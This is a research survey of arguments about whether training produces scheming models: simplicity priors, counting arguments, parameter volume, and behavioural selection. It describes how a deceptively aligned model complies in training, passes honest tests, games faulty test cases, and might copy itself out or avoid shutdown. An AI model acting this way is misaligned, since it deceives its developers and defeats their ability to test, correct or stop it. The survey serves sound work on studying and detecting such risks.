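A schemer is a model that behaves well in training as a means to some further goal of its own. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues that schemers have an advantage if training favours simple models. He compares three models that behave equally well in training:

- An internally aligned model has the developers' objective as its own goal.
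- A corrigibly aligned model wants to do what the developers want, and works out what that is.
- A deceptively aligned model wants something else in the long run, such as gold coins, and does what the developers want so that it can get the coins later.

Hubinger assumes that internally aligned models, corrigibly aligned models and schemers all need the same knowledge of the world and the same planning procedure, so that only their goals differ in length. An internally aligned model has to store the whole training objective. A corrigibly aligned model has to store an accurate way of identifying that objective, which may also be long. A schemer can have the simplest possible long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to do what the developers want during training. It doesn't need to store the training objective in its goal, since it can work out what the developers want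 while it is running. If the training objective is complicated enough, the schemer's goal will be the shortest.

How much this matters depends on how many bits shorter the schemer's goal is. At 10 bits, the prior makes it about a thousand times more probable, and Hubinger thinks developers might be able to overcome that. At 10,000 bits, they may have to change training fundamentally. He says it is unclear which figure is closer to the truth.

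The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), tries to estimate how much capacity a model would save by having a simpler goal, and concludes that it may be very little. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If it uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up to a million parameters. Leaving honesty out of the goal would then save at most a millionth of the model's capacity.

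Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to fake it. Once the model has the concept, the goal only needs a pointer to it. Carlsmith sees no obvious reason why a pointer to a complex concept should be longer than a pointer to a simple one. Fifty bits are enough to point to any of 2^50 concepts. At one parameter per bit, the pointer would take up 50 parameters in a trillion-parameter model.

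A difference of 50 bits is a tiny share of a model's capacity, but under a prior that halves with every bit, it makes the simpler goal about 10^15 times as probable. Whether Carlsmith's estimate is reassuring depends on how training favors simpler goals. If it favors them because they free parameters for other work, which Carlsmith finds the most convincing reason for a simplicity bias, then using 50 fewer parameters out of a trillion should hardly matter. If a model's probability instead falls exponentially with its length, which Carlsmith declines to assume, the same difference could decide which goal the model learns.

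Carlsmith also points out that if training selects very strongly for simple goals, and the path it takes doesn't matter, the resulting schemer should have an extremely simple goal, perhaps to maximise hydrogen, even if training was about gold coins and hydrogen never came up. He doubts this prediction. One could say instead that concepts used often in training are easier for the model to turn into goals, but this would also make the developers' intended goal more likely. Overall, he thinks schemers probably can have simpler goals, though the difference may be quite small.

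### Goals, pointers and whole models

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use simplicity to reach a more comforting conclusion. They propose a "Scientist AI", a system that explains observations instead of pursuing goals. It would hold many theories about the world, with a prior that falls exponentially with each theory's length. They consider whether a theory might contain a hidden agent with an agenda. Specifying the agent would make the theory longer, and just 10 extra bits would reduce its prior probability by a factor of 2^10 = 1,024. They expect an elaborate agenda to need many more than 10 bits, although they say the threat needs more research.

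The two arguments can both be right, because they measure the lengths of different things:

| Argument | Thing described | Alternatives compared | Shorter alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | The goal of a model that already makes plans | The training objective and the simplest long-term goal | Simplest long-term goal |
| Carlsmith | A pointer to a concept the model already has | Pointers to the intended goal and to the easiest schemer goal | Schemer goal, perhaps by very little |
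| Bengio and colleagues | A whole theory of the data | A theory with a hidden agenda and one without | No agenda |

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the planning procedure takes 200 bits, the training objective 100 and the simplest long-term goal 20, all on top of the world model that every system needs. A schemer then takes 220 extra bits, an aligned agent takes 300, and a system that only predicts takes none. Under the prior, the schemer is 2^80 times as probable as the aligned agent, and the pure predictor is 2^220 times as probable as the schemer.

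Which candidates to compare depends on what the developers train the system to do. If they train it to run a company, only the schemer and the aligned agent remain, because a pure predictor fails at the task. The predictor is still a candidate, and has the advantage, if they train the system only to explain data. However, a hidden agenda might need fewer bits than Bengio and colleagues suggest, because a theory that explains human behaviour already has to describe agents and could reuse that description.

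Hubinger's assumption that everything except the goal has the same length is also questionable. A schemer has to reason about when to cooperate and when to stop, and Carlsmith notes that this may take parameters that other models don't need. If the extra reasoning took 80 bits to encode, a goal that was 80 bits shorter would not make the schemer shorter overall.

The length of an agent can also be very different from the length of its goal. A program that presses coloured buttons at random is very short. But a utility function that ranks each of its first million presses strictly above the alternatives would have to encode those presses, which takes about two million bits. A prior that favours simple agents might give this program a lot of probability, while a prior that favours simple goals would give it almost none.

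### Does "simple" just mean "likely"?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that simplicity may explain nothing here. An efficient language gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses. If "simple" means "short in such a language", then calling a goal simple just means calling it likely, and we can't use our everyday sense of simplicity to find out which goals are likely.

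The choice of code matters because a simplicity prior can reproduce any prior P over goals, apart from rounding, if the code is built to fit P. Such a code gives each goal g a description of about −log₂ P(g) bits, so a goal with probability 1/8 gets 3 bits. This works both for a forecaster who is nearly sure that AI will share its users' goals and for one who is nearly sure it won't.

Even "longer goals are less probable" is a weaker claim than it appears. There are only finitely many descriptions of each length, so any prior over infinitely many goals must give very little probability to each goal beyond some length. Such a prior could still favour 1,000-bit goals over 10-bit ones.

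The claim that simpler things are more probable is substantive only if one chooses the measure of simplicity first and then checks whether simple things are more common. Carlsmith cites experiments, discussed by Chris Mingard in 2021, that did this for neural networks. They measured a function's simplicity by how much a standard compression method would shorten its list of outputs. Networks with randomly chosen parameters computed simple functions more often than complex ones. The result could have gone the other way, so "simple" here doesn't just mean "likely". But these experiments concern functions from inputs to outputs, and a preference for simple functions need not be a preference for simple goals.

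One common explanation of neural networks' bias toward simplicity doesn't apply to goals. Hubinger thinks real-world data tend to follow simple patterns, so networks with this bias predict better. Carlsmith replies in a footnote that, unless there are objective moral truths, there is no correct goal for a simple guess to match. The bias might still extend to a network's goals, much as a person who has learned to trust simple theories in physics might prefer a simple morality.

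The mathematics of Solomonoff's prior also gives no reason to think simpler goals are more probable. Sterkenburg points out that the same class of priors can be defined without mentioning short programs. These priors predict well in the long run because they give some probability to every computable pattern, and it isn't clear what a preference for simplicity adds.

Belrose and Pope also parody the argument for schemers with an argument that training should favour memorising over generalising, although trained networks usually generalise. In the parody, memorising is simpler because a network that memorises its training examples can do something very simple everywhere else, such as always answering zero, whereas a network that generalises has to give complicated answers to new questions.

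The parody doesn't work if we measure the size of the whole program. To memorise a thousand sums of four-digit numbers, a network has to store about 14 bits per answer, or 14,000 bits in total, while a rule for addition might take a few hundred. A schemer doesn't need this storage because it works out its answers instead of memorising them. Belrose and Pope make a stronger point when they ask which kind of simplicity training favours.

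### Charging for running time

Description length doesn't measure how much computation a model needs to work out its answers. An internally aligned model can pursue the training objective directly, while a schemer that wants gold coins, for example, first has to work out that pleasing its developers now will get it more coins later. Hubinger accepts that schemers are slower for this reason, so a prior that penalises running time counts against them.

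Whether the penalty changes the ranking depends on its form. One version charges one bit each time the running time doubles:

cost = length + log₂(running time)

If a schemer's goal is 10 bits shorter, it keeps its advantage unless it takes more than 1,024 times as long to run. If scheming adds 1% to the running time, the penalty is about a seventieth of a bit. A penalty of one bit for every extra step of reasoning would be much harsher, and eleven steps would reverse the ranking. Hubinger notes that ordinary neural networks have something closer to a hard limit, because a network's size determines how much it can compute. Such a limit rules out schemers whose extra reasoning doesn't fit within it, but does not penalize the others.

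The milder penalty on running time does have a large effect on one exotic possibility. Some people worry that the shortest program for a set of data might simulate a universe with very simple laws, in which agents evolve and then produce the right output as part of their own plan. The plan would add nothing to the program's length, because it would develop while the program ran. But if the simulation took 10^60 times as long to run as an ordinary explanation of the data, the penalty would add about 200 bits. Carlsmith gives such arguments little weight in any case.

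Hubinger doubts that developers could use a speed penalty to avoid schemers, because he expects it to make models worse. He cites a translation experiment with language models of different sizes, in which the smallest models that could fit the training data did worst on new data. He treats a model's size as a measure of how much it computes, and concludes that real-world data favour short programs over fast ones. But a model with fewer parameters is also simpler by the parameter-based measure that Carlsmith prefers, so the experiment could also count against a simplicity prior.

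Hubinger also considers penalising the average running time over all inputs instead of the longest. This would favour a model that answers easy questions directly and schemes only on hard ones, where the extra reasoning might be worth the time. Developers who tested such a model on easy questions would see no sign of scheming.

Bengio and colleagues argue that limited computation favours safety. In their analogy, the equations of quantum physics cover large molecules in principle, but working out their consequences takes so much computation that a limited system makes better predictions with the approximate rules of chemistry. Similarly, a theory with a hidden agenda would have to use some of its computation for planning, which would make its predictions worse. They call this a "double penalty", since such a theory is longer and also fits the data less well. With more computing power, the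 penalty for wasted computation should shrink, but the penalty for length would remain.

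## Count trained networks by how often training finds them

Description length is only a proxy for how often training would produce each goal. Nobody can train a future AI a hundred times to measure that frequency, so forecasters count something else. In the best-known attempt, forecasters count the possible models that would do well in training and conclude that most of them are schemers.

### More ways to be a schemer

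Carlsmith sets out this argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during each training episode. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well. It can value gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them (such as round gold objects), or the reward itself. A schemer can want paperclips, staples or happiness, because almost any long-term goal can lead it to score well. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore score well, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

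Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not endorse it. Its last step assumes that training is about equally likely to pick any model on the list, which he sees no good reason to believe. The fact that most arrangements of car parts aren't cars doesn't make cars hard to build. Even a huge majority of schemer goals might matter little. Suppose there were 2^100 schemer goals for every other goal, and each step of training could halve the number of goals remaining. A hundred extra steps would offset that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million.

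Training would favor those steps if schemers performed slightly worse, and Carlsmith suspects that they do. In his toy calculation, a model can take fewer than 10,000 steps of reasoning per input, and a schemer uses ten of them to work out that it should cooperate. That is about 0.1% of its computation, while a simpler goal saves at most a millionth of its parameters.

Carlsmith does endorse another version, the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so schemers deserve substantial probability unless someone has a specific reason to think training avoids them. Carlsmith admits that this is "not especially principled". The argument still depends on the number of goals that could lead to scheming, and not only on the lack of a reason to rule it out. A model might also cooperate in training because it wants the lab's staff to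 get raises, but he wouldn't give that much probability just because nothing rules it out. He also wonders whether schemers seem likely to him partly because the people around him take them so seriously.

He gives the example of Bob, who ate out in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. The probability that Bob ate Chinese food is 91% if every restaurant is equally likely, and 33% if every cuisine is. A forecaster who doesn't know whether Bob chooses by restaurant or by cuisine, and weights the two equally, gets 62%. The hazy argument falls somewhere between these two ways of counting, but it has no rule for choosing the weights.

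### The same argument predicts overfitting

Belrose and Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* with a parallel argument about overfitting, which is when a network fits its training examples without learning the pattern behind them. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits only has to get the training examples right and can do almost anything on other inputs. More networks therefore overfit than generalise, so by this argument training should produce one that overfits. Before deep learning, people commonly expected models with more parameters than training examples to overfit.

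Their example is a network that adds two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible mappings from inputs to answers, or about 1.10 × 10^430,100,828. The network trains on 992 problems. Only about one mapping in 10^4,267 fits them all, but that still leaves about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561. Practically none of these can add. One picked at random would have about a 1 in 10^19 chance of getting at least half of ten new problems right. Yet trained networks do learn to solve new problems.

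The count also wrongly implies that wider networks should generalise worse, because they can compute more functions and most of those are bad. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better.

Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but do badly on new examples. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* by training "poisoned" networks, which they rewarded for right answers on the training examples and for wrong answers on a second set drawn from the same source. On a toy problem, separating two interlocking spirals of points, the poisoned networks fit the training data almost perfectly but scored under 53% on the test, where guessing gets 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%. On photographs of house numbers, a poisoned network scored 28.2% on the test and an ordinary one 97.1%, though both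 got every training example right.

Huang and colleagues also started the poisoned training from points along the path that ordinary training had taken on the toy problem. They found a bad network close to every starting point, even though ordinary training passes by all of these networks.

### Counting settings of the parameters

Training usually starts from randomly chosen parameters and changes them in small steps, each of which reduces the error on some of the examples. This method is stochastic gradient descent. The probability that it produces a function f is

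P(f) = ∫ P(start at θ) × P(training from θ ends at f) dθ

where θ is a complete setting of the network's parameters. A function is likely if training reaches it from a large share of the starting points. It doesn't matter how many other functions there are with some property in common, except through the share of starting points that lead to them.

Many parameter settings can compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Suppose 20,000 bits describe a network completely, and a rule for addition uses 300 of them. The other 19,700 can take any values, so 2^19,700 settings contain the rule. Memorising 992 sums takes about 14,200 bits and leaves 5,800 free, so only about 2^5,800 settings contain the table of answers, counting every way of handling other sums. Far more functions memorise the sums than follow the rule, but the settings that contain the rule outnumber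 the memorising settings by a factor of about 2^13,900.

Hubinger made essentially this reply to Belrose and Pope. In his view, a proper counting argument has always been about programs or parameters, and it correctly predicts that networks generalise. Counting this way avoids the problem in the addition example, but it also means that the variety of goals schemers could have doesn't by itself make scheming more likely. For scheming to be likely, schemers must take up a large share of the parameter settings, which brings back the question of how many bits a schemer saves.

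The number of settings doesn't determine the result of training either, because the result also depends on the steps training takes. Suppose 90% of the settings that fit the training data belong to type A and 10% to type B, but gradient descent leads to type B from 70% of starting points. Drawing parameters at random until they fit the data would produce type A 90% of the time, while gradient descent would produce it only 30% of the time.

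### How closely training follows volume

The volume of a group of networks is the share of parameter space it occupies. According to the volume hypothesis, networks generalise mainly because, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well have far more volume than those that generalise poorly.

Huang and colleagues measured how far they could move from a trained network, in thousands of random directions, before its error passed a limit. For the house numbers, the regions around good networks were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in volume than those around poisoned ones. A small difference in width can produce a gap this large. In a network with 270,000 parameters, a region 10% wider in every direction has more than 10^11,000 times the volume.

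*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) is the classic direct comparison of gradient descent with random sampling. It tests whether gradient descent finds each function about as often as someone would by drawing parameters at random and keeping only the draws that fit the training data. The second procedure is Bayesian inference, with the distribution of random starting parameters as the prior.

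In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues used gradient descent to train a million networks to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 examples. Each network then labelled 100 new digits, which can be labelled in about 10^30 ways. They compared the resulting labellings with a million samples from an approximation to the Bayesian procedure. For the most common labellings, the two frequencies typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The same few dozen labellings made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The average error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples.

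Mingard and colleagues concluded that the bias towards good functions is mostly present before training starts, and that the choice of optimiser and its settings have smaller effects. But their approximation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and later tests on finite networks disagreed. In 2024, Peleg and Hein drew parameters at random until a network fit up to 32 training examples, and found that such networks did worse on new data than trained ones. In 2026, Yang and colleagues used a method from molecular physics on larger datasets, and found that in many cases the typical network that fit the data did at least as well as a carefully trained one.

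In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the amount of training data explained the difference. They used small image classifiers in which every weight is +1 or −1. Almost no random network fits hundreds of images, so instead of sampling networks at random, they used a computer search that flipped a few weights at a time and steered away from combinations of training and test accuracy it had already visited often. How strongly the search has to avoid a combination shows how many networks have it.

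For their basic network, these are the percentages of new images classified correctly by the typical random network that fits the training data and by networks that gradient descent trained on all the examples at once:

| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, trained | Clothing, random | Clothing, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
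| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

Guessing would get 10%. Volume therefore accounts for much of the success, and gradient descent adds to it. In most cases it adds less as the data grow, but with 600 images it still adds 13.5 points for digits and 9.1 for clothing. Pakman and colleagues present this as a way to reconcile the earlier results, but caution that networks with two-valued weights are not a model of large-scale training.

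They also object to volume as a basic explanation. Whether a network generalises well depends on which test it faces, and parameter space contains no information about that. They think architectures give more volume to simple functions, and that networks generalise well when the right answer is simple. Belrose and Pope write that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise the way humans want. If the bias is really towards simple functions, it will favour the goal humans want only when that goal is also simple in the relevant sense.

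Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated volumes for larger networks, including Pythia, a language model with 31 million parameters. They put the chance of drawing Pythia, or a close neighbour that behaves almost identically, from its starting distribution at about 1 in 10^360,000,000. They also found that a poisoned image classifier had a smaller volume than an ordinary one at the end of training, though it had a larger volume for much of training. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) similarly reports that adding mislabelled images equal to about 3% of the original training set was enough to shrink a network's volume noticeably.

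Scherlis and Belrose still think it "likely false" that training samples exactly as a Bayesian would. One reason is that gradient descent moves fastest in the directions where error changes most steeply, so it doesn't spread evenly within a region. They find it more plausible that the chance of training ending up in a given region is roughly proportional to the region's size. For future work, they suggest testing this directly by measuring the set of starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour. They also hope volume estimates might one day help detect scheming, but nobody has yet measured what share of the volume schemers take up.

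### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian models, offers another way to measure how much room a solution has. Let V(c) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose error is at most c above the minimum. As c shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

V(c) ∼ c^λ

The exponent λ is called the local learning coefficient. If a network has two parameters, x and y, and its error is x² + y², then λ is 1, and lowering the error limit by a factor of 100 leaves a hundredth of the volume. If the error is just x², y doesn't matter, λ is 1/2, and the same change leaves a tenth of the volume. Solutions that leave more parameters free to vary thus have smaller coefficients, and researchers use λ to measure a network's complexity.

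Scherlis and Belrose prefer to estimate the volume itself, because λ describes only how fast it shrinks as c approaches zero. Suppose one region has volume 1,000,000 × c and another has volume √c. The second has the smaller λ, but the first is larger for every c above 10^−12. λ alone may therefore not be enough to predict which solution training will find. The theory also assumes Bayesian learning, so its relevance to trained networks depends on how closely gradient descent resembles Bayesian learning.

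### Where training starts

All these estimates assume a random starting point, and the starting point can matter a lot. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) describes a way to construct starting points, using the training inputs but not their correct labels, from which ordinary gradient descent finds solutions that fit the training data but generalise badly.

Developers typically train a language model to predict text and then train it further for the behaviour they want. The second stage starts from a network that has already learned concepts and habits, so volumes under the original random distribution may be a poor predictor of which networks the second stage produces. To apply the formula to the second stage, one would have to replace the random distribution with the distribution of networks that the first stage produces.

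### A schemer passes the test

The addition example is a limited guide to scheming because overfitting is easier to detect by testing a network on new inputs. If a network has memorised its training sums and its other answers are arbitrary, it gets a new sum right with probability 1/19,999, while a network that can add is certain to get it right. One correct answer therefore favours the network that can add by a factor of almost 20,000.

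A competent schemer also gets the new sum right, because its plan requires it. If a schemer and an aligned model both answer correctly with probability 1, then correct answers, however many, don't help us tell which one we have. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that every long-term goal is compatible with all the problems a model solves in training, because solving them is the best way to serve the goal. So although deep learning's success on held-out tests refutes the counting argument for overfitting, we would see the same success if the models were schemers.

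This doesn't make schemers probable. It means only that good test scores can't rule them out, and whatever probability they had beforehand remains.

Another commenter cited a video game experiment as evidence about goals themselves. An agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it still ran to the right when the coin was elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed this. Astronomically many strange goals would also have fitted those few episodes, but the agent learned the intended one. The first commenter answered that agents this simple can't scheme, so any strange goal that would have led to bad play was at a disadvantage. That seems right, so the experiment is evidence against counting goals in general but not against schemers in particular.

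### Should Bob's golf change the forecast?

Carlsmith accepts that his way of reasoning would have given overfitting a substantial probability before anyone had trained large networks, but he doesn't think this discredits it. He compares it to guessing what Bob did last week by counting the venues in his town, which has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. The count favors the cinema, but we learn that Bob went golfing. Carlsmith doubts that this should much change our view of where Bob had dinner, and asks what better method his critics have for someone who knows nothing of Bob's tastes.

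The probability of a schemer depends on why training rarely finds overfitting networks. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that training follows the count of goals, which would make the probability of a schemer 90%, and a 50% chance that it doesn't, which would make it 20%. The overall probability is then 55%. If training rarely finds overfitting networks because it never follows counts of any kind, the forecaster should lower the estimate to 20%. If the reason has nothing to do with goals, the estimate should stay at 55%.

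The analogy makes the counting argument look slightly stronger than it is. Bob's taste in food may be unrelated to his taste in sport, but the same gradient steps give a network both its answers and its goals, so what we learn about one should carry over to the other to some extent. Carlsmith allows for this, and asks which property training prefers that explains good generalisation and also excludes schemers. Behaving consistently in training and afterwards does not exclude them, because a schemer pursues the same goal throughout and only its circumstances change.

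Belrose and Pope do suggest some answers. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs do, while a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could now escape. Deep networks also behave like collections of shallower ones, which may make long chains of reasoning hard to learn. These arguments are better than the parody because they concern the training process, but the essay only sketches them. The second is weaker for a model that can write out its reasoning step by step.

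They also think the parody defeats the hazy argument as well as the strict one, since there are equally "lots of ways" to overfit. They conclude that the probability of schemers arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Rejecting the principle of indifference only removes a reason for a high probability, so the 0.1% figure depends on their claims about which networks training tends to produce.

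Turner, whose own theorems count rearrangements of goals, wrote in 2024 that counting arguments provide almost no evidence that a model trained to predict text, and then lightly trained on human feedback, will scheme. He thinks a repaired argument would have to estimate how much of parameter space leads to scheming, which is much harder than counting functions. He excluded systems deliberately trained to act autonomously, which is a large exception because developers do train such systems.

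### Are goals basic enough to count?

A forecaster could reject the count of functions and keep the count of goals by using Huemer's principle, which applies indifference only to the facts that explain the others. If a network's goal explains its behaviour, the forecaster could be indifferent between goals without being indifferent between behaviours, and the parallel with overfitting would not hold.

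This requires a view that Belrose and Pope call goal realism. On this view, an AI stores its goal in one place, a "goal slot", and has separate machinery that would pursue whatever the slot contained. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that an AI learns many habits for different situations and that its goal is just a short way for people to describe those habits.

They give two main reasons to doubt that training produces a goal slot. First, machinery that could serve any goal is inefficient, because it has to keep information that is useless for the current goal and can't take shortcuts that suit only the current task. Second, an internal objective may not be what the system as a whole pursues. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many operation plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest risk. With more and more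 plans to choose from, it would find plans that fool the scorer rather than start blackmailing administrators. One such plan is to clean the operating room forever and never operate.

Critics replied that evolution also shapes organisms as wholes, yet organisms are still highly modular. Carlsmith pointed out that goals explain some human behaviour in an ordinary way. He buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there and knows the flight will take him. If AI systems come to plan like this, their goals will explain their actions too.

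The dispute matters less to the forecast than either side suggests. Even if a goal explains an AI's behaviour, training explains the goal, so Huemer's principle leads back to the random starting point and the integral over θ. Two models can behave identically in training and differently when they have a chance to seize control. A reductionist forecaster may refuse to call this a difference in goals but still has to say which behaviour is more likely.

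### Bertrand's chords again

A forum discussion in May 2026 compared counting arguments with Bertrand's paradox. According to the opening post, "a random superintelligence" is as incomplete a phrase as "a random chord", because both leave out how the draw is made. Describing a complicated system by its goal alone is like drawing the globe on a flat map. Greenland looks nearly as large as Africa on some maps, and a class of goals can likewise look large or small depending on the description.

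One critic replied that the choice of distribution hardly matters here. Among all possible weight settings of a gigantic network, the critic argued, a few would be superintelligent, and a tiny fraction of those would be friendly. Making friendly ones common would require building a lot of specific information into the distribution. The post's author answered with an example from biology. Hardly any of the possible DNA strings that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution gave legs to many such animals.

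The critic is probably right that random weights would almost never give a friendly network, but the same is true of almost everything that training achieves. By Scherlis and Belrose's estimate, nobody would ever draw Pythia at random, yet training produced it. The useful comparison is between the friendly and unfriendly networks that training could reach, and friendly networks' small share of all possible networks doesn't show which kind training is more likely to find. In the end, the author granted that counting provides some evidence, though less when the count is further from how developers train real systems, and the critic agreed that most of the work is finding out how training changes the odds.

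## Ask what the training process selects for

Commenting on Gallow's argument about random desires, Belrose dismissed the usual measures over goals as arbitrary, but made an exception for how often the training procedure developers actually use would produce each goal. A forecaster who knew these frequencies, called the training-induced distribution, wouldn't have to choose between descriptions of the possible goals, because the distribution is a fact about a process, like the share of faulty bulbs a factory produces. But a laboratory that has trained one large model has seen only one draw from this distribution, and developers may not have chosen the training procedure for a model that doesn't exist yet.

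Measuring how much parameter space each kind of network fills is one way to approximate the distribution. Another is to list the motives a trained model might have and ask how well a model with each of them would have done in training:

P(motive | training result) ∝ P(motive) × P(training result | motive)

The second factor covers selection, and the first is a narrower prior than before. It represents inductive bias, meaning whatever makes training more likely to find one motive than another that would have done just as well.

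Asking what training selects for requires a list of candidate goals. *What goals will AIs have?* offers one for a hypothetical system called Agent-3. It includes a distorted version of the goals the developers wrote down, high scores on the training metric, and things that merely correlated with high scores in training, such as knowledge or resources. A goal that isn't on the list gets probability zero whatever the evidence, so it makes sense to reserve some probability for "something else", though it is hard to say how well "something else" would do in training.

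### Motives that earn reward

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) work this method out in some detail in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They start with "cognitive patterns", computations inside an AI that influence what it does. For example, a pattern might make a robot reach for rubbish whenever rubbish is in view. If that earns reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the circuits responsible, and the pattern gains influence over later behaviour. They call a pattern a motive if it favours whichever actions the AI expects to bring about some result X. X could be the number of paperclips in the distant future or just a closing bracket after an opening one. They don't claim that a network has a separate part for each motive, so people who doubt that AI systems store their goals in a "goal slot" can use the model too.

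One example is a coding agent whose reward in each training episode is the number of test cases it passes plus a score from a reward model, a network that judges its answers. A motive that leads to higher reward gains more influence over the finished system. The forecaster draws these causes and effects as a diagram, works out what a capable agent with a given motive would do, and follows the arrows from those actions to the motive's influence after training.

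Training selects most strongly for three kinds of motive. An agent that wants reward does everything that raises reward. So does a schemer, such as an agent that wants paperclips in the distant future and can make them only once developers have deployed it. A mixture of narrow motives can do equally well if each covers situations the others miss, for instance one motive for passing tests and another for scoring well with the reward model. Mallen and Shlegeris call such a mixture a kludge. They expect kludges to do poorly when training keeps introducing new kinds of task, but a few motives might be enough if developers use only a few ways to calculate reward.

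The goal developers intended often earns less than the maximum reward. If some of the test cases are wrong, an agent that only wants to write correct code fails them, while an agent that wants reward passes them. Suppose honest work earns 95% as much reward as gaming the tests, and each round of training multiplies a motive's influence in proportion to its reward. After 100 rounds, the influence of the motive to game the tests has grown by a factor of about 170 relative to the honest motive. Developers can repair the tests, or they can tell the agent during training that they want it to pass faulty tests too, so that following instructions no longer reduces its reward. Researchers call this second approach inoculation prompting.

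Real training doesn't select this thoroughly. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without ever having tried some of the cheats that would have earned reward. Training never reinforces those cheats, so the models stay closer to the text-predicting networks they began as. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore advise against assuming a model has the motive that earns the most reward, because a motive that earns slightly less but has a much higher prior may be more probable.

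A lot then depends on the prior. Simplicity and the large number of long-term goals might favour schemers, while the extra reasoning that scheming requires counts against them. The prior may also favour the goals developers intend, because developers describe them at length to a network that has learned to imitate people.

Training may also remove reasoning that it never exercises. A schemer has to keep something like the rule "seek reward only while this serves the long-term goal". During training, seeking reward always serves that goal, so the schemer never has a reason to stop. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that the reasoning for deciding when to stop might disappear, if it ever formed, and leave an agent that wants reward or something close to it. That is plausible for a schemer that never checks whether it should stop, but one that keeps checking is still using this reasoning,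 even if it always decides to continue.

### Three motives and one test

If two motives lead to the same behaviour in training, the second factor in the formula is the same for both, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the prior. Evidence about behaviour can distinguish them only if they lead to different behaviour in some situation.

Suppose a model has performed perfectly in training, and a forecaster considers three motives for it: the intended goal, reward, and a hidden long-term goal that the model serves by complying for now. The developers then run what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, in which they credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful. The model passes by refusing. A model with the intended goal passes with probability 0.95, and a reward-seeker with probability 0.5. A model with a hidden goal passes with probability 0.9,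 because it usually works out that it would lose its chance of deployment by accepting.

| | Intended goal | Reward | Hidden goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of passing | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Prior of the first forecaster | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After the pass | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Prior of the second forecaster | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| After the pass | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The pass is strong evidence against reward-seeking but hardly any evidence against the hidden goal. The first forecaster now thinks a hidden goal is more probable than before, because the probability taken from reward-seeking has to be redistributed among the other hypotheses. The two forecasters' probabilities for a hidden goal still differ by a factor of almost four.

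More tests of the same kind add evidence slowly. If the results are independent, each pass multiplies the odds of the intended goal over the hidden one by 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, so it takes 43 passes to get from even odds to ten to one. Assuming independence is optimistic, since a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it. And if a model with a hidden goal passed 99% of the time, each pass would be slight evidence *for* the hidden goal, because a model with the intended goal sometimes makes mistakes and passes only 95% of the time.

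Harder tests help more. Mallen and Shlegeris note that schemers have temptations that other models lack, such as copying themselves out of the laboratory or deliberately doing safety research badly. A schemer that can't tell a trap from a real opportunity may reveal itself. If such traps lowered the schemer's chance of passing from 0.9 to 0.6, about five independent passes would be enough for ten-to-one odds against scheming.

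By the same arithmetic, a test selects for some motives over others when developers discard the models that fail. Out of 3,000 models, 1,000 with each motive, 2,350 would pass the original test, and 900 of those would be schemers, the models with a hidden goal. The test would remove 100 schemers but raise their share from 33% to 38%. Mallen and Shlegeris expect plain reward-seekers to have trouble with developers' testing, because the behaviour that earns the reward also gives them away. Schemers avoid this problem because they want to reach deployment.

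None of this accounts for a model that thinks about its own motives and changes them. The later post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* calls this the most important omission.

### Goals that fit the training data

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár use this leftover uncertainty to prove a theorem about shutdown. They define a training-compatible goal as a reward function under which the agent's actions in training were optimal, and assume that the trained agent has one of these goals, picked at random. They then consider a new situation where the agent can either shut down or avoid it. Under further simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent will probably avoid shutting down.

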